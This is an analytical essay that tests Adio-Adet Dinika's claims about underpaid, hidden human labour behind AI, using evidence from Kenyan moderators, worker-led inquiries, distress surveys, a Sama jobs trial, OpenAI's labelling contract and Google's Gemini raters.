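# Adio-Adet Dinika on the hidden human labour behind AI

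## Dinika's argument and the ideas it builds on

Adio-Adet Dinika is a political scientist who studies the people whose work goes into artificial intelligence, mainly in Africa. He argues that AI systems, from social media moderation filters to chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on badly paid human labour, and that the companies selling these systems hide that labour. He has a master's degree in public administration from the University of Zimbabwe and a doctorate from the Bremen International Graduate School of Social Sciences. His dissertation, *Digital Labour Mirage* (2024), draws on more than 60 interviews and focuses on Rwanda, South Africa and Zimbabwe. He has since done fieldwork in Kenya. He is now a postdoctoral researcher at ZeMKI, a media research centre at the University of Bremen, and a fellow of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit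 Gebru founded after leaving Google. He also co-leads the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers research their own workplaces and publish their findings. In a Heavybit podcast interview, *Ep. #11, Ghost Workers with Adio Dinika of DAIR Institute*, he described himself as a researcher and added, "but I'm also an activist".

### Data work and the supply chain

Data work is the human labour of preparing, labelling, checking or moderating the data and outputs of AI systems. Much of it is annotation, which means sorting files, attaching keywords, or marking which parts of a photograph belong to which object. In *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, Williams and Miceli (2023) point out that companies also ask workers to produce new data by recording their voices or uploading selfies and pictures of their homes.

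Suppose a social media company wants an automated filter for hate speech in Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia and Eritrea. The filter learns from examples, so someone has to read posts and label each one as hate speech or not. The company hires an outsourcing firm such as Sama, which has its headquarters in San Francisco and an office in Nairobi. Sama recruits a Tigrinya speaker to label one post after another, sets the hours and pay, and counts the output. The labels go back to the social media company, which deletes the posts marked as hate speech so that users don't see them. Its engineers can also add the labelled posts to the examples from which the filter learns.

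Most of this is based on a real arrangement. Dinika's essay *The Human Cost Of Our AI-Driven Future*, published in Noema magazine in September 2024, describes how Meta, which owns Facebook, hired Sama, which recruited Tigrinya and Amharic speakers in Nairobi to moderate posts. Workers in such an arrangement have a contract with the outsourcing company but not with Meta. Freelancers on platforms such as Remotasks don't have even that. When the Heavybit host suggested that someone local sets the working conditions, Dinika corrected her, saying that the company in his Kenyan research was American and made the rules.

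### Five claims

The Noema essay is the fullest statement of Dinika's argument. It mixes reporting with polemic and makes five claims that need to be tested separately, because some could be true even if others are false.

Dinika's argument rests on the claim that AI depends on human labour. He says that a person makes the final call behind "almost every AI decision" and that the software is often "a crude first filter". He cites Amazon's automated shops, where about 1,000 workers, mostly in India, tracked customers and recorded their purchases by hand, according to the news site The Information. Amazon confirmed that it hired people to check videos, but denied the number and denied that they watched shoppers live. Dinika does not always distinguish between people who make a decision while the customer waits and people who labelled training examples a year earlier. The phrase "final call"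 fits only the live decision. The weaker claim, that people prepared and corrected the data, is much easier to defend and is enough for the rest of his argument. He was judging the systems of 2024 when he remarked that software misses sarcasm and cultural context, and models have become far more capable since.

Dinika also holds that companies hide the labour. In *Data Workers' Inquiry*, he and Milagros Miceli, a sociologist and computer scientist who leads the project with him, describe it as "rendered invisible by design". He argues that crediting an algorithm lets a company reassure its users and escape blame when something goes wrong. The means of hiding the labour include marketing and non-disclosure agreements. One worker's agreement barred her from describing her job even to her psychotherapist, so she said she worked for a call centre. It is hard to prove that companies hide the labour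 by design, because those in many industries use subcontractors and confidentiality clauses for ordinary reasons, such as protecting the privacy of users whose posts moderators read. Those reasons do not explain a clause that stops a worker from describing her job to her therapist.

According to Miceli and Dinika, the work is cheap because outsourcing companies seek out people with few alternatives: slum residents in Kenya, refugees, and migrants in Germany who would lose their right to stay if they lost the job. Dinika also notes that moderating a less widely supported language usually means recruiting in the countries where people speak it. This explains some of the pattern in where the work is done, but not why it is poorly paid.

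The usual defence of the pay is that it beats local alternatives. Dinika told Heavybit about a company that employed refugees and defended itself this way. He answered that paying three dollars where everyone else pays two is no favour when the minimum wage in the United States or Germany is twelve. (The figure is about right for Germany, but the US federal minimum was $7.25.) Both sides can have their numbers right, because the company is comparing the wage with what the worker could otherwise earn, while Dinika is comparing it with what the company would have to pay at home. Williams and Miceli would rather tie pay to the nature of the work and the value it generates. This seems to me the fairest of these principles, though also the hardest to turn into an hourly rate.

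Dinika's largest claim is that exploitation is "a systemic feature of the industry". He bases this on interviews with more than 20 workers in Kenya and similar accounts that the Inquiry collected from Germany, Venezuela, Colombia, Syria and Lebanon. The spread of these accounts across countries and contractors is evidence against blaming a single bad employer, but they can't show how common the abuses are, because the workers weren't chosen at random. Incentives are a better argument, because a developer that chooses labelling contractors on price and can disclaim responsibility for their staff will tend to get poor conditions, whether or not anyone intends them. Meta told Dinika that it requires its contractors to provide round-the-clock on-site support and private healthcare from the first day. If the workers' contrary accounts are right, one contractor may have broken its terms, or Meta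 may have had little reason to check, and only the second explanation would support calling the problem systemic.

Dinika's remaining claim is that the promise of systems that need no human moderators serves to justify the harm moderators suffer now, although building those systems takes still more human labour. He calls the AI narrative "a smokescreen". He quotes no executive offering this justification, so the claim is his interpretation of how the industry behaves. He was more guarded when the Heavybit host asked whether automation might remove these jobs, conceding that it might "at some point" but saying that it had not yet done so. In March 2026, Koebler still found underpaid Kenyan workers behind AI training, moderation and sex chatbots (*AI Is African Intelligence*, 2026).

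### Ghost work and data colonialism

Dinika's argument draws on two ideas that are easy to confuse. The anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computational social scientist Siddharth Suri coined the term "ghost work", in their 2019 book of that title, for the unseen human labour that keeps automated services running. Williams and Miceli apply it to short, on-demand tasks that people do through companies like Sama or through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Their most literal example is from Madagascar, where workers watched the feeds of supposedly AI-powered security cameras day and night and picked out the anomalies themselves. They also cite a survey by a London investment firm that found no evidence of AI in 40 percent of 2,830 European "AI start-ups". That figure is weaker support than it looks, because a start-up without AI may be running ordinary software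 with no hidden workforce.

Data colonialism is Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias's term for the appropriation of human life as data, which they compare to the colonial seizure of land and resources. People can be subject to it without working for the company that takes their data. Tech Policy Press' *How Digital Colonialism Threatens Kenya's Silicon Savannah* gives the example of Tala and Branch, lending apps that turn Kenyans' transaction records into credit scores while most of the profit goes to shareholders abroad. A borrower's complaint would be about consent and ownership, whereas a data labeller's would be about pay, hours and injury. Neema Iyer's typology of "digital extractivism", which appears on the website of Stanford's AI institute, HAI, lists digital labour and data extraction as separate types.

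Dinika brings the two together in *Trapped in the Matrix* (2024), a paper on African labour platforms. A ride-hailing driver supplies labour and data at the same time. The platform takes a commission on the trip and records the driver's movements, refusals and ratings, which it uses to manage that driver. Dinika borrows from Couldry and Mejias in treating workers' data as a resource that platforms extract. A programmer in Zimbabwe complained to him of "constant data extraction about every small task". The selfie jobs that Williams and Miceli describe are an even clearer example of the combination, because the worker is paid specifically to hand over personal data.

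Dinika also builds on the work of Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, who argued in 1965 that a state could be independent in name while outsiders directed its economy. Dinika argues that global platforms draw value from African workers, leave little development behind, and run on technology designed elsewhere.

The paper's evidence is only indirectly about AI training. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Dinika interviewed 41 people: 15 online freelancers, 12 ride-hailing drivers, eight workers on small online tasks and six delivery workers. He says that general conclusions would need larger samples. The paper is good evidence about how platforms control people, but it offers only an analogy for the labelling industry.

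### How far the colonial comparison holds

The comparison works best as a description of who owns what. Jili (2026), in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, examines each layer of Africa's digital economy. American companies dominate the apps and operating systems, while Chinese companies sell most of the phones and build much of the physical network. African operators such as Safaricom and MTN run the telephone services with foreign equipment and finance, and the European Union shapes much of the law. African workers are concentrated in low-value roles such as content moderation and data labelling. Salami (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development*, adds that companies usually move African users' data off the continent and profit from it elsewhere. By her count, 36 of 54 African countries had data protection laws, and only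 26 of those had an authority to enforce them.

It is less convincing on consent, because data workers sign contracts and receive wages, and some platform workers have their own plans for the money. Dinika describes a driver in Johannesburg who was paying his way through an accountancy degree, and a designer in Kigali who was building a client list for her own agency.

Drivers switched between Uber, Bolt and inDrive depending on the hour and district, and motorcycle taxi drivers in Rwanda stopped work together rather than accept digital meters. Defenders of the colonial comparison answer that colonial employers used contracts too. Africa Is Country's *The gig economy's false promise* (2025) compares mining companies that kept workers in debt through company housing and provisions with ride-hailing companies that encourage drivers to borrow for a car many will never pay off. The parallel is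 fair for drivers, but a labeller in a Nairobi office has no car loan, so for that worker the comparison has to rest on the lack of other jobs.

African governments are a bigger difficulty, because they are often the customers. At least 11 of them have spent over $2 billion on Chinese-built surveillance systems, according to Global Issues' *African Governments Are Using "smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* (2026). African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* describes states that pay for the control room before they set up any oversight of it. A government that buys cameras to watch its own citizens is hard to describe as only a victim. One definition that Salami adopts refers to "Western tech companies", which leaves out suppliers such as Huawei. The geography does not fit neatly either, because the Data Workers' Inquiry found migrants in Germany in much the same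 position as moderators in Kenya.

The defenders' best reply is that they mean a pattern of power, which can outlast foreign rule. Data-Pop Alliance's *The Return of East India Companies* traces this idea to the sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who called it the "coloniality of power". Data & Society's *Tech Colonialism Today* looks for hierarchy and paternalism, as when outsiders design a solution without the full participation of the people it is meant for. Nkrumah's theory can also account for the governments, since he would have expected a formally independent state to buy its systems abroad. But if a foreign company taking data and an African ministry buying cameras both confirm the theory, it is difficult to say what would count against it. Dinika's claims about labour do not depend on the theory, because payslips and medical evidence can show whether a moderator in Nairobi earns too little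 or comes away injured.

### Digital sovereignty

Dinika supports digital sovereignty, meaning African states' control over their own data, infrastructure and technological direction. His current project at ZeMKI covers it, along with African AI governance and democratic cooperation between countries. African governments have backed the idea. In a declaration on AI adopted in Kigali in April 2025, they called for the continent to create AI as well as consume it.

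Bulelani Jili, an assistant professor at Georgetown University, doubts that the usual policies lead to sovereignty. From research in Kenya, he concludes that pursuing it can deepen dependence, because the projects rely on foreign capital, equipment and expertise. His main example is training. Kenya teaches AI, cybersecurity and data science in the name of national independence, but the programmes bring global technology companies into public institutions, fit the teaching to demand abroad, and prepare people for the lower-paid jobs in the industry. In *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* (2025), Jili describes the same problem in countries that build data centres to rely less on the United States and Europe, with Huawei offering to help. In the subtitle, he calls the result the "leasing" of African sovereignty.

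Supporters' answers vary in strength. ACTS's *Data was never free* concedes that some governments have used sovereignty as an excuse for internet shutdowns and for spying on the opposition, but replies that bad practice is no reason to drop the principle. This addresses abuse but does not answer Jili's point about dependence. Lawrence Zhang, a Canadian policy expert cited in the Institute for Security Studies' *Data centre investments are a gamble for Africa*, would focus on tight contracts, encryption and procurement rules instead of costly buildings. This answers the objection more directly, because a government can bargain over terms without owning the hardware. Jili thinks African states have some power to negotiate, but within narrow limits.

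Dinika's views are close to Jili's on some of these points. In his dissertation he warned that Rwanda's drive to teach young people digital skills risked widening inequality. Yet in *Trapped in the Matrix* he recommends training schemes with support from "tech industry partners", which is close to the arrangement that Jili criticises in Kenya. Jili's objection does not apply to Dinika's other recommendations, such as collective bargaining rights and minimum pay, because workers can benefit from these whoever owns the servers.

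## Evidence from workers and from measurement on pay and injury

Dinika interviewed more than 20 workers in Kenya for his Noema essay and tells three of their stories at length. All three had moderated content for Sama in Nairobi.

### Two moderators at Sama

Abrha was 26 and had a thriving business in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, when Ethiopian and Eritrean forces attacked his town in February 2021. He fled to Nairobi with a small backpack and what cash he could grab. The Ethiopian government had shut down Tigray's internet, so for months he didn't know what had happened to his family. Sama needed people who could read Tigrinya and Amharic, and hired him to moderate posts that came mostly from the war he had just escaped.

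He did this eight hours a day, five days a week. He saw a bombing in his home town, and one day he came across his cousin's body. He also had to decide whether angry posts by other Tigrayans counted as hate speech, and he didn't see how he could be neutral about that. He had always hated smoking but became a chain smoker. After Sama ended his and the other moderators' contracts, he couldn't find another job in Nairobi and went back to Tigray, although it was still unsafe.

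Botlhokwa Ranta left a child behind in South Africa to work for Sama, which had promised to help reunite them. She says the company later offered only part of the cost, and wanted to take that out of her pay. When her sister died, her boss refused to move her to less disturbing material, although there was an opening. Then her baby daughter went into hospital, and Ranta found out that Sama had stopped paying into her health insurance while still deducting the contributions from her wages.

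Meta requires contractors to provide on-site support and private healthcare, which should have prevented much of this. It told Dinika that it also offers technical tools to limit exposure to graphic material. According to Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content*, Meta says that it has its partners independently audited and that contractors are responsible for day-to-day conditions. Sama has called many of the allegations inaccurate or misleading, though its chief executive has expressed regret over taking the Meta contract. Ranta's insurance claim is the easiest of these disputes to settle, because the payslips and the insurer's records would show who is right.

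### How workers investigated their own workplaces

The Data Workers' Inquiry began with Milagros Miceli's doubts about her own research. She had won awards for papers on data workers, but the workers' conditions had stayed the same. In 2023 she approached Dinika, then a doctoral student, who helped her turn a rough idea into a proposal, as Miceli recalls in *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*. They modelled the inquiry on a questionnaire that Karl Marx published in 1880. Marx asked French workers 100 questions about their jobs, on the theory that only workers could fully describe their own conditions.

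*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) describes how 25 workers in ten countries produced 21 works between 2023 and 2025. The organisers recruited data workers who were already involved in some way in organising their colleagues. Each agreed to work 50 to 70 hours over two or three months at 35 euros an hour, the pay of a new researcher at a German university. The total of 1,750 to 2,450 euros equals several months' pay for a moderator in Nairobi.

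The workers took classes in research methods and data management, and each had an adviser from the organising team. They chose their own questions and interviewed or surveyed their colleagues, with a budget to pay those colleagues for their time. They chose the format too, so the results include comics, podcasts and animated films as well as written reports. The team helped with editing and disguised names and voices where necessary, and local lawyers checked every work before publication. Anyone may reuse the works with credit, so a journalist can quote one without asking its author to relive the experience in another interview.

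Some inquiries led to practical help. Ranta's inquiry, a zine about migrant women at Sama, revealed a group of dismissed workers stranded in Nairobi with debts and expiring visas. The organisers and their partners set up a fund that got 11 women home.

### One inquiry in detail

Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan moderated Facebook posts at Sama from March 2021 until the company laid off 260 moderators in January 2023. *Content moderation* (Gebrekidan, 2024) combines her own experience with interviews and questionnaires from more than 15 former colleagues.

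Several of the moderators thought they were applying for call-centre work. Training lasted three weeks and used much milder material than they saw afterwards. They then had to review posts for eight hours a day, with one hour for meals, rest and the toilet. Anyone whose accuracy fell below 90 percent lost a quarterly bonus of $100. Moderators could take a 20-minute "wellness break" twice a week, but had to ask for it in a group chat, and Sama later cut it to once a week. Moderators described the counsellors as unqualified and suspected them of reporting to management. The software had a feature for blurring disturbing images, presumably one of Meta's technical tools, but moderators had to remove the blur before they could make a decision. Many turned to alcohol, antidepressants or other drugs.

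The report also helps explain cases like Abrha's. Sama hired its first eight Tigrinya speakers in March 2021, four months into the war, and only about a dozen more the following year. So few people could read the language that a refugee who couldn't bear the war footage had almost nobody to hand it to. Sama put the Tigrinya and Amharic speakers in one team, although their communities were on opposite sides of the war, and they argued over what counted as hate speech. Their decisions also helped train Facebook's automatic filters.

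Gebrekidan reports basic pay of $1.50 an hour, or about 40,000 Kenyan shillings a month after tax. These figures don't quite match, because a 40-hour week at $1.50 an hour comes to about $260 a month, and 40,000 shillings was worth more than $300 at the time. After TIME magazine reported on conditions at Sama, the company raised monthly pay to 60,000 shillings.

Her account can also be used to check Dinika's claim that moderators must often review "hundreds" of items an hour. Sama's moderators had to deal with each item within 50 seconds, which is 72 an hour, or 576 in an eight-hour shift. Fast workers could beat that rate, but probably not by enough to reach even 200 an hour, which would leave only 18 seconds for each item. "Hundreds" therefore fits a shift at Sama better than an hour, though Dinika's claim may be accurate elsewhere. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental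 Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, cite typical decision times of 10 to 30 seconds, or 120 to 360 items an hour. Moderators can face pressure over pay as well as speed. Testimony in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* describes workers losing money for missing their targets even when the content was complex and unclear.

### What worker research can establish

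An inquiry like Gebrekidan's is good at showing how harm comes about. Outside researchers would struggle to learn that moderators have to unblur images or beg for breaks, especially when workers have signed non-disclosure agreements. This is the best argument for treating workers as experts, as Miceli and colleagues do. But knowing one workplace well doesn't show how common its problems are. The organisers chose people already active in organising, partly because such people had the networks to cope with retaliation. They are more likely than their colleagues to have grievances, and may interview colleagues who share them.

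The organisers also acknowledge that they worried about exposing workers to retaliation, and about how far they could edit a piece before it stopped being the worker's own. Miceli wrote that every suggested edit felt like "a small betrayal". She also regretted not bringing in a trauma therapist sooner, since the research was retraumatising some of the people doing it. One participant supported neoliberal economic policies and criticised socialism, which conflicted with the project's Marxist roots. This shows that the organisers did not require political agreement, though one dissenter is little evidence of a range of political views across the group. Workers also disagreed about what they had in common, and some who labelled data on gig platforms thought content moderators were better protected than they were.

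Interviews by other organisations broaden the evidence. The labour rights group Equidem spoke to 113 data labellers and moderators in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines and found PTSD, drug dependency and union-busting, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, an investigation by the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, drew on court records, internal emails and the allegations of 30 former workers. So many people are unlikely to have invented similar experiences, but these sources don't show how common such experiences are either.

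### Surveys and clinical assessments

*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Dinika co-authored, surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries, nearly all of whom had worked on Meta's platforms or TikTok. It measured their distress with the CORE-10, which asks ten questions about the past week, each scored from 0 to 4. A total of about 20 marks moderate-to-severe distress. The moderators averaged 21.9, compared with 9.9 for the general population, and 55 percent scored in the moderate-to-severe range or worse.

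The Meta group did worst, with 38 of 49 in that range. The paper reports 47 percent for TikTok, but its breakdown (14 of 44 current moderators and 16 of 34 former ones) gives 38 percent.

These percentages can't be applied to African moderators in general. The researchers recruited through moderators' online groups, with help from union groups, and 62 percent of the respondents had already left the work. They left out current Meta moderators to avoid exposing them to scrutiny by their employer, so everyone in the Meta group had lost or left the job. Unemployment probably accounts for some of the distress, since former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who hadn't.

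The survey compares the African group with 160 moderators whom Spence and DeMarco studied at a single international company, mostly in Asia and North America. Those moderators averaged 10.7, but 29 percent of them saw distressing content daily, while 66 percent of the African group saw it several times a day. In Spence and DeMarco's data, daily exposure goes with a score four to five points higher. If everyone at that company had been exposed daily, the average would have been roughly 14, still far below the African group's 21.9. The difference in exposure therefore explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

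How respondents were recruited may explain some of the rest. The company itself passed the survey to its staff, and about 80 percent replied, so that sample was less likely to include only the unhappiest people. But some may have been reluctant to complain in a survey that came through their employer, even though it was anonymous.

Working conditions are the other likely explanation. Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed 15 of their respondents, who described expired work permits, constant monitoring and low pay. None found the companies' wellness programmes helpful, and all doubted that what they told a counsellor would stay private. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, 69 percent were not worried about confidentiality. A current TikTok moderator calculated that two therapists could see at most 42 people a day, while more than 200 worked the shift.

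Former TikTok moderators also scored higher than current ones (21.1 versus 17.2). Abdelkadir and colleagues take this as a sign of lasting trauma, and they may well be right. But they surveyed each person only once, so it is also possible that the most distressed moderators left first.

The clinical evidence comes from one of the Kenyan lawsuits. Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist and head of mental health services at Nairobi's Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with PTSD and other conditions, according to Stockwell's (2024) *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*. The news brief *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content* reports that 81 percent had severe PTSD symptoms. The examinations took place about a year after the moderators had stopped working, and many were still in "a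 precarious emotional state", according to Kanyanya's affidavit, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*.

A psychiatrist's diagnosis is stronger evidence than a ten-item questionnaire. However, there was no comparison group, and a law firm filed the reports to support a claim against Meta and Sama. Even so, it is hard to believe that injury was rare at Sama. If all 140 were among the 260 people laid off in January 2023, more than half of that group were ill, even if everyone else was healthy. The share would be lower if some of the 140 had left earlier. The diagnoses alone can't separate the effects of the job from those of earlier trauma, which matters for refugees like Abrha but less for the many moderators who came from countries at peace.

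### The Sama trial and the local-wage defence

The best evidence in Sama's favour is a randomised trial conducted in 2016–2020 (Innovations for Poverty Action, *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*). Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021, *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*) worked with the company to randomly assign 1,115 applicants for a training course to three groups. A control group of 281 received nothing, 286 received ten days of training in digital work, and 548 received the training plus a referral for a job at Sama.

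After about two and a half years, the people with a referral were earning 37 percent more than the control group. The increase was 60 percent for women and 26 percent for men. Those with a referral also worked 22 percent more hours, had an unemployment rate ten percentage points lower, and rated their lives half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Training alone produced no significant gain in earnings overall. Only about half of those with a referral ever worked at Sama, so the benefit to the people who got jobs there was probably larger. Earnings per hour rose only about 12 percent, so much of the gain in earnings came from working more hours.

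Atkin and colleagues put Sama's average pay at $301 a month including benefits, about two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage. This supports the argument that such jobs pay better than the local alternatives. Spread over 22 nine-hour shifts, however, that pay is about $1.50 an hour, the same rate that Gebrekidan gives as an example of exploitation.

Other employers may pay less than Sama. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) reports that workers at outsourcing centres barely make more than the minimum wage once unpaid overtime and redone tasks are included. Unpaid time probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Sama's workers would have had to work more unpaid hours than paid ones to bring their pay down to that level.

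However, the trial is about labelling, including tagging images and classifying data for clients such as Google and Walmart, and it reported no measure of trauma. Most of the evidence of injury is about moderation. This difference weakens Dinika's argument when he generalises from moderators to all data workers, and it equally weakens any defence of the Facebook contract that cites the trial.

Kings, one of the men in Dinika's essay, worked as both a data labeller and a content moderator. He grew up in Kibera, a slum in Nairobi, and was unemployed when Sama hired him to label data. He was thrilled, despite the small pay. Sama then offered him a promotion to content moderator for slightly more money, and he accepted without knowing what the job involved. He spent his days looking at child sexual abuse. The images came back to him at home, he could no longer be intimate with his wife, and she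 left him. The labelling job may well have made him better off, as it did for people in the trial, but it is hard to believe that a slight raise made up for the harm he suffered as a moderator.

A higher wage can compensate someone for a dangerous job only if the person knows about the danger and the extra pay is large enough. Recruits who expected call centre work did not know about the danger. Those who had moved from another country also found it hard to leave once they found out, because their work permits depended on their employer.

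Beating the local alternative is also too easy a test of fair pay. People rarely take a job they expect to leave them worse off, so where unemployment is high, almost any wage that attracts applicants will pass. The comparison is much more useful for judging what would happen if the jobs disappeared. On the trial's evidence, many labellers would be poorer, which is a reason to improve the work rather than withdraw it.

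Defenders can reply that better pay and conditions might drive the work away. This is a real risk for any one country, and Abdelkadir and colleagues note that Meta has since moved moderation from Kenya to Ghana. Sama's history is ambiguous on this point. The company raised its moderators' monthly pay by half after the bad publicity, and the contract lasted about another year before Meta ended it.

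## Evidence on how much chatbots depend on human raters

Most of the workers described so far dealt with social media posts or images. Dinika extends his argument to chatbots, which need people to judge their answers.

### How human feedback training works

A company builds a chatbot from a language model, a program that has learned to continue text by processing an enormous amount of it. Continuing text is different from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a large model from Meta had to finish a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

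Developers correct this with human feedback training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first write model answers to sample questions, and the language model learns to imitate them. It then produces two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Once raters have made many such choices, the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives every answer a score, r. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula for turning two scores into a prediction:

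P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(rA-rB)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being picked by the rater. If A leads by one point, its chance is about 73 percent, and if it leads by three points, about 95 percent. Suppose A leads by one point but the rater picks B. The reward model had given B only about a 27 percent chance, so training lowers A's score and raises B's. In the last stage, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

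In that last stage, the reward model scores answers in place of the raters. It can score far more than they read, so a small group can have a large effect. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for *InstructGPT*, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They were mostly English speakers who had done well on a screening test. Yet the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni, in an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, called human feedback "the single most impactful change" behind the quality of models such as GPT-4. If she is right, chatbots can depend heavily on a small number of raters.

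### OpenAI's contract with Sama

In the best-known case of African labour behind a chatbot, workers labelled toxic text rather than comparing answers. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, which was also moderating for Facebook. About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported for TIME that OpenAI used the labelled passages to train a detector, which it built into ChatGPT to catch toxic text before users saw it. OpenAI confirmed this and said the work also helped to remove toxic material from training data.

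Perrigo examined payslips and internal documents and interviewed four of the workers. He found that they took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, while the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama replied that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, but would not say which jobs paid the higher amounts. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover its premises, benefits and supervisors.

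The two sides also disagree about the workload. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which would mean the most junior labellers took home 5 to 8 cents a passage. Sama said the target was 70. OpenAI said the contracts were worth about $150,000, enough for 12,000 hours at $12.50 an hour, or roughly 1,300 shifts. That comes to about 93,000 passages at 70 a shift, which fits "tens of thousands", or 200,000 at 150 a shift. Sama's figure looks more plausible, unless several people labelled each passage or supervisors accounted for many of the hours.

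All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. OpenAI replied that it set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling, and that it understood workers could refuse any task without penalty. Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. It had just collected 1,400 images for OpenAI in a separate pilot, and a billing document listed some of them as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and blamed a miscommunication. When the work ended, most labellers moved to other projects and lost a $70 monthly bonus for handling explicit content, while others lost their jobs.

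This is strong evidence that ChatGPT's original safety filter depended on poorly paid Kenyan labour, but the amount of labour was small. Five people working nine-hour shifts for a year would put in about 12,000 hours.

### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

Google's raters do work much closer to the comparisons in human feedback training. In September 2025 the Guardian reported on thousands of people who rated and corrected answers from Google's chatbot, Gemini. They worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, and most were in the United States. The newspaper spoke to ten of them, according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*.

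Tangermann reports in *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* that raters' pay ranged from $16 to $21 an hour. Rachel Sawyer, a "generalist rater", said nobody had warned her that she would see distressing content. Another rater had to work quickly through answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and imagined a newly diagnosed patient reading what she had edited.

One worker told the Guardian that the time allowed for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. This halved the wage cost of a task, from $8 to $4 at $16 an hour and from $10.50 to $5.25 at $21. In 2023 Bloomberg found contractors earning as little as $14 an hour to review answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. The same investigation, as quoted by OSNews, found deadlines as short as three minutes;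 at $14 an hour, a three-minute task would cost 70 cents.

Dinika told the Guardian that AI is "a pyramid scheme of human labor", with raters as the "middle rung". The phrase works better as a description of the layers between Google and a rater than as a literal claim that money from new recruits pays earlier ones, which nobody has accused GlobalLogic of. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the campaign group TechEquity, found that at least seven staffing firms supplied GlobalLogic with workers, some of whom got no paid leave.

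Dinika also told the newspaper that the "AI safety promise collapses the moment safety threatens profit". Some evidence suggests that haste affects the work. In 2023 a rater at Appen, another contractor, wrote to the US Congress that the pace would make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025, and 87 percent said they regularly received tasks without enough training. More than half of those with time limits said the limits were often too short for accurate work. The two groups recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so the percentages may overstate the problem. They also don't show that Gemini's answers became less safe. Testing Dinika's claim would require comparing raters' error rates before and after a cut in task time, and finding out whether Google knew of any increase.

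### Whether the ratings train Gemini

Google disputed that these workers make its AI smart. It said "quality raters" provide outside feedback that helps it measure its systems, but that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

A rater who chooses between two answers can't tell whether Google uses the choice to train a reward model or to measure how often people prefer the new version of Gemini to the old one. A worker at GlobalLogic told the Guardian that raters had no idea how their work was being used. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google's search results for the contractor Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that he sees results from two versions of the search algorithm side by side. This sounds like measurement, and Google's phrase "quality raters" may refer to people like him.

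Other evidence makes Google's reply about the Gemini raters less convincing. The article excerpted by the AI Now Institute lists Google among the companies that use human feedback training, which means people's preferences shape its models. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which summarises an investigation by WIRED, reports that the better-qualified "super raters" rewrote Gemini's answers as well as reviewing them. Scoring answers would be a cheaper way to measure quality, but developers need rewritten answers for the first stage of training, in which a model imitates answers written by people. The rewriting doesn't prove that the raters' work was used for training, because rewritten answers can also serve as a standard for testing.

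WIRED also saw internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using human ratings to train a system that would rate answers automatically. If Google then used the automatic ratings in training, the raters would be shaping Gemini indirectly. Even in ordinary human feedback training, ratings affect the chatbot only through the scores of a reward model trained on them. Because Google's statement says "directly", it could be literally true even if the raters' judgements had a large effect on Gemini. Google could settle this by saying whether any of GlobalLogic's ratings or rewritten answers go into training data, including the data for automatic raters.

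### "Almost every AI decision" and the 80 percent figure

Dinika was writing about content moderation when he said that a person makes the final call behind "almost every AI decision". He also mentioned Amazon's shops and M, a former Facebook assistant that he calls more human than software. The claim is wrong for an ordinary chatbot, because raters influence its answers in advance but nobody approves an answer before the user sees it.

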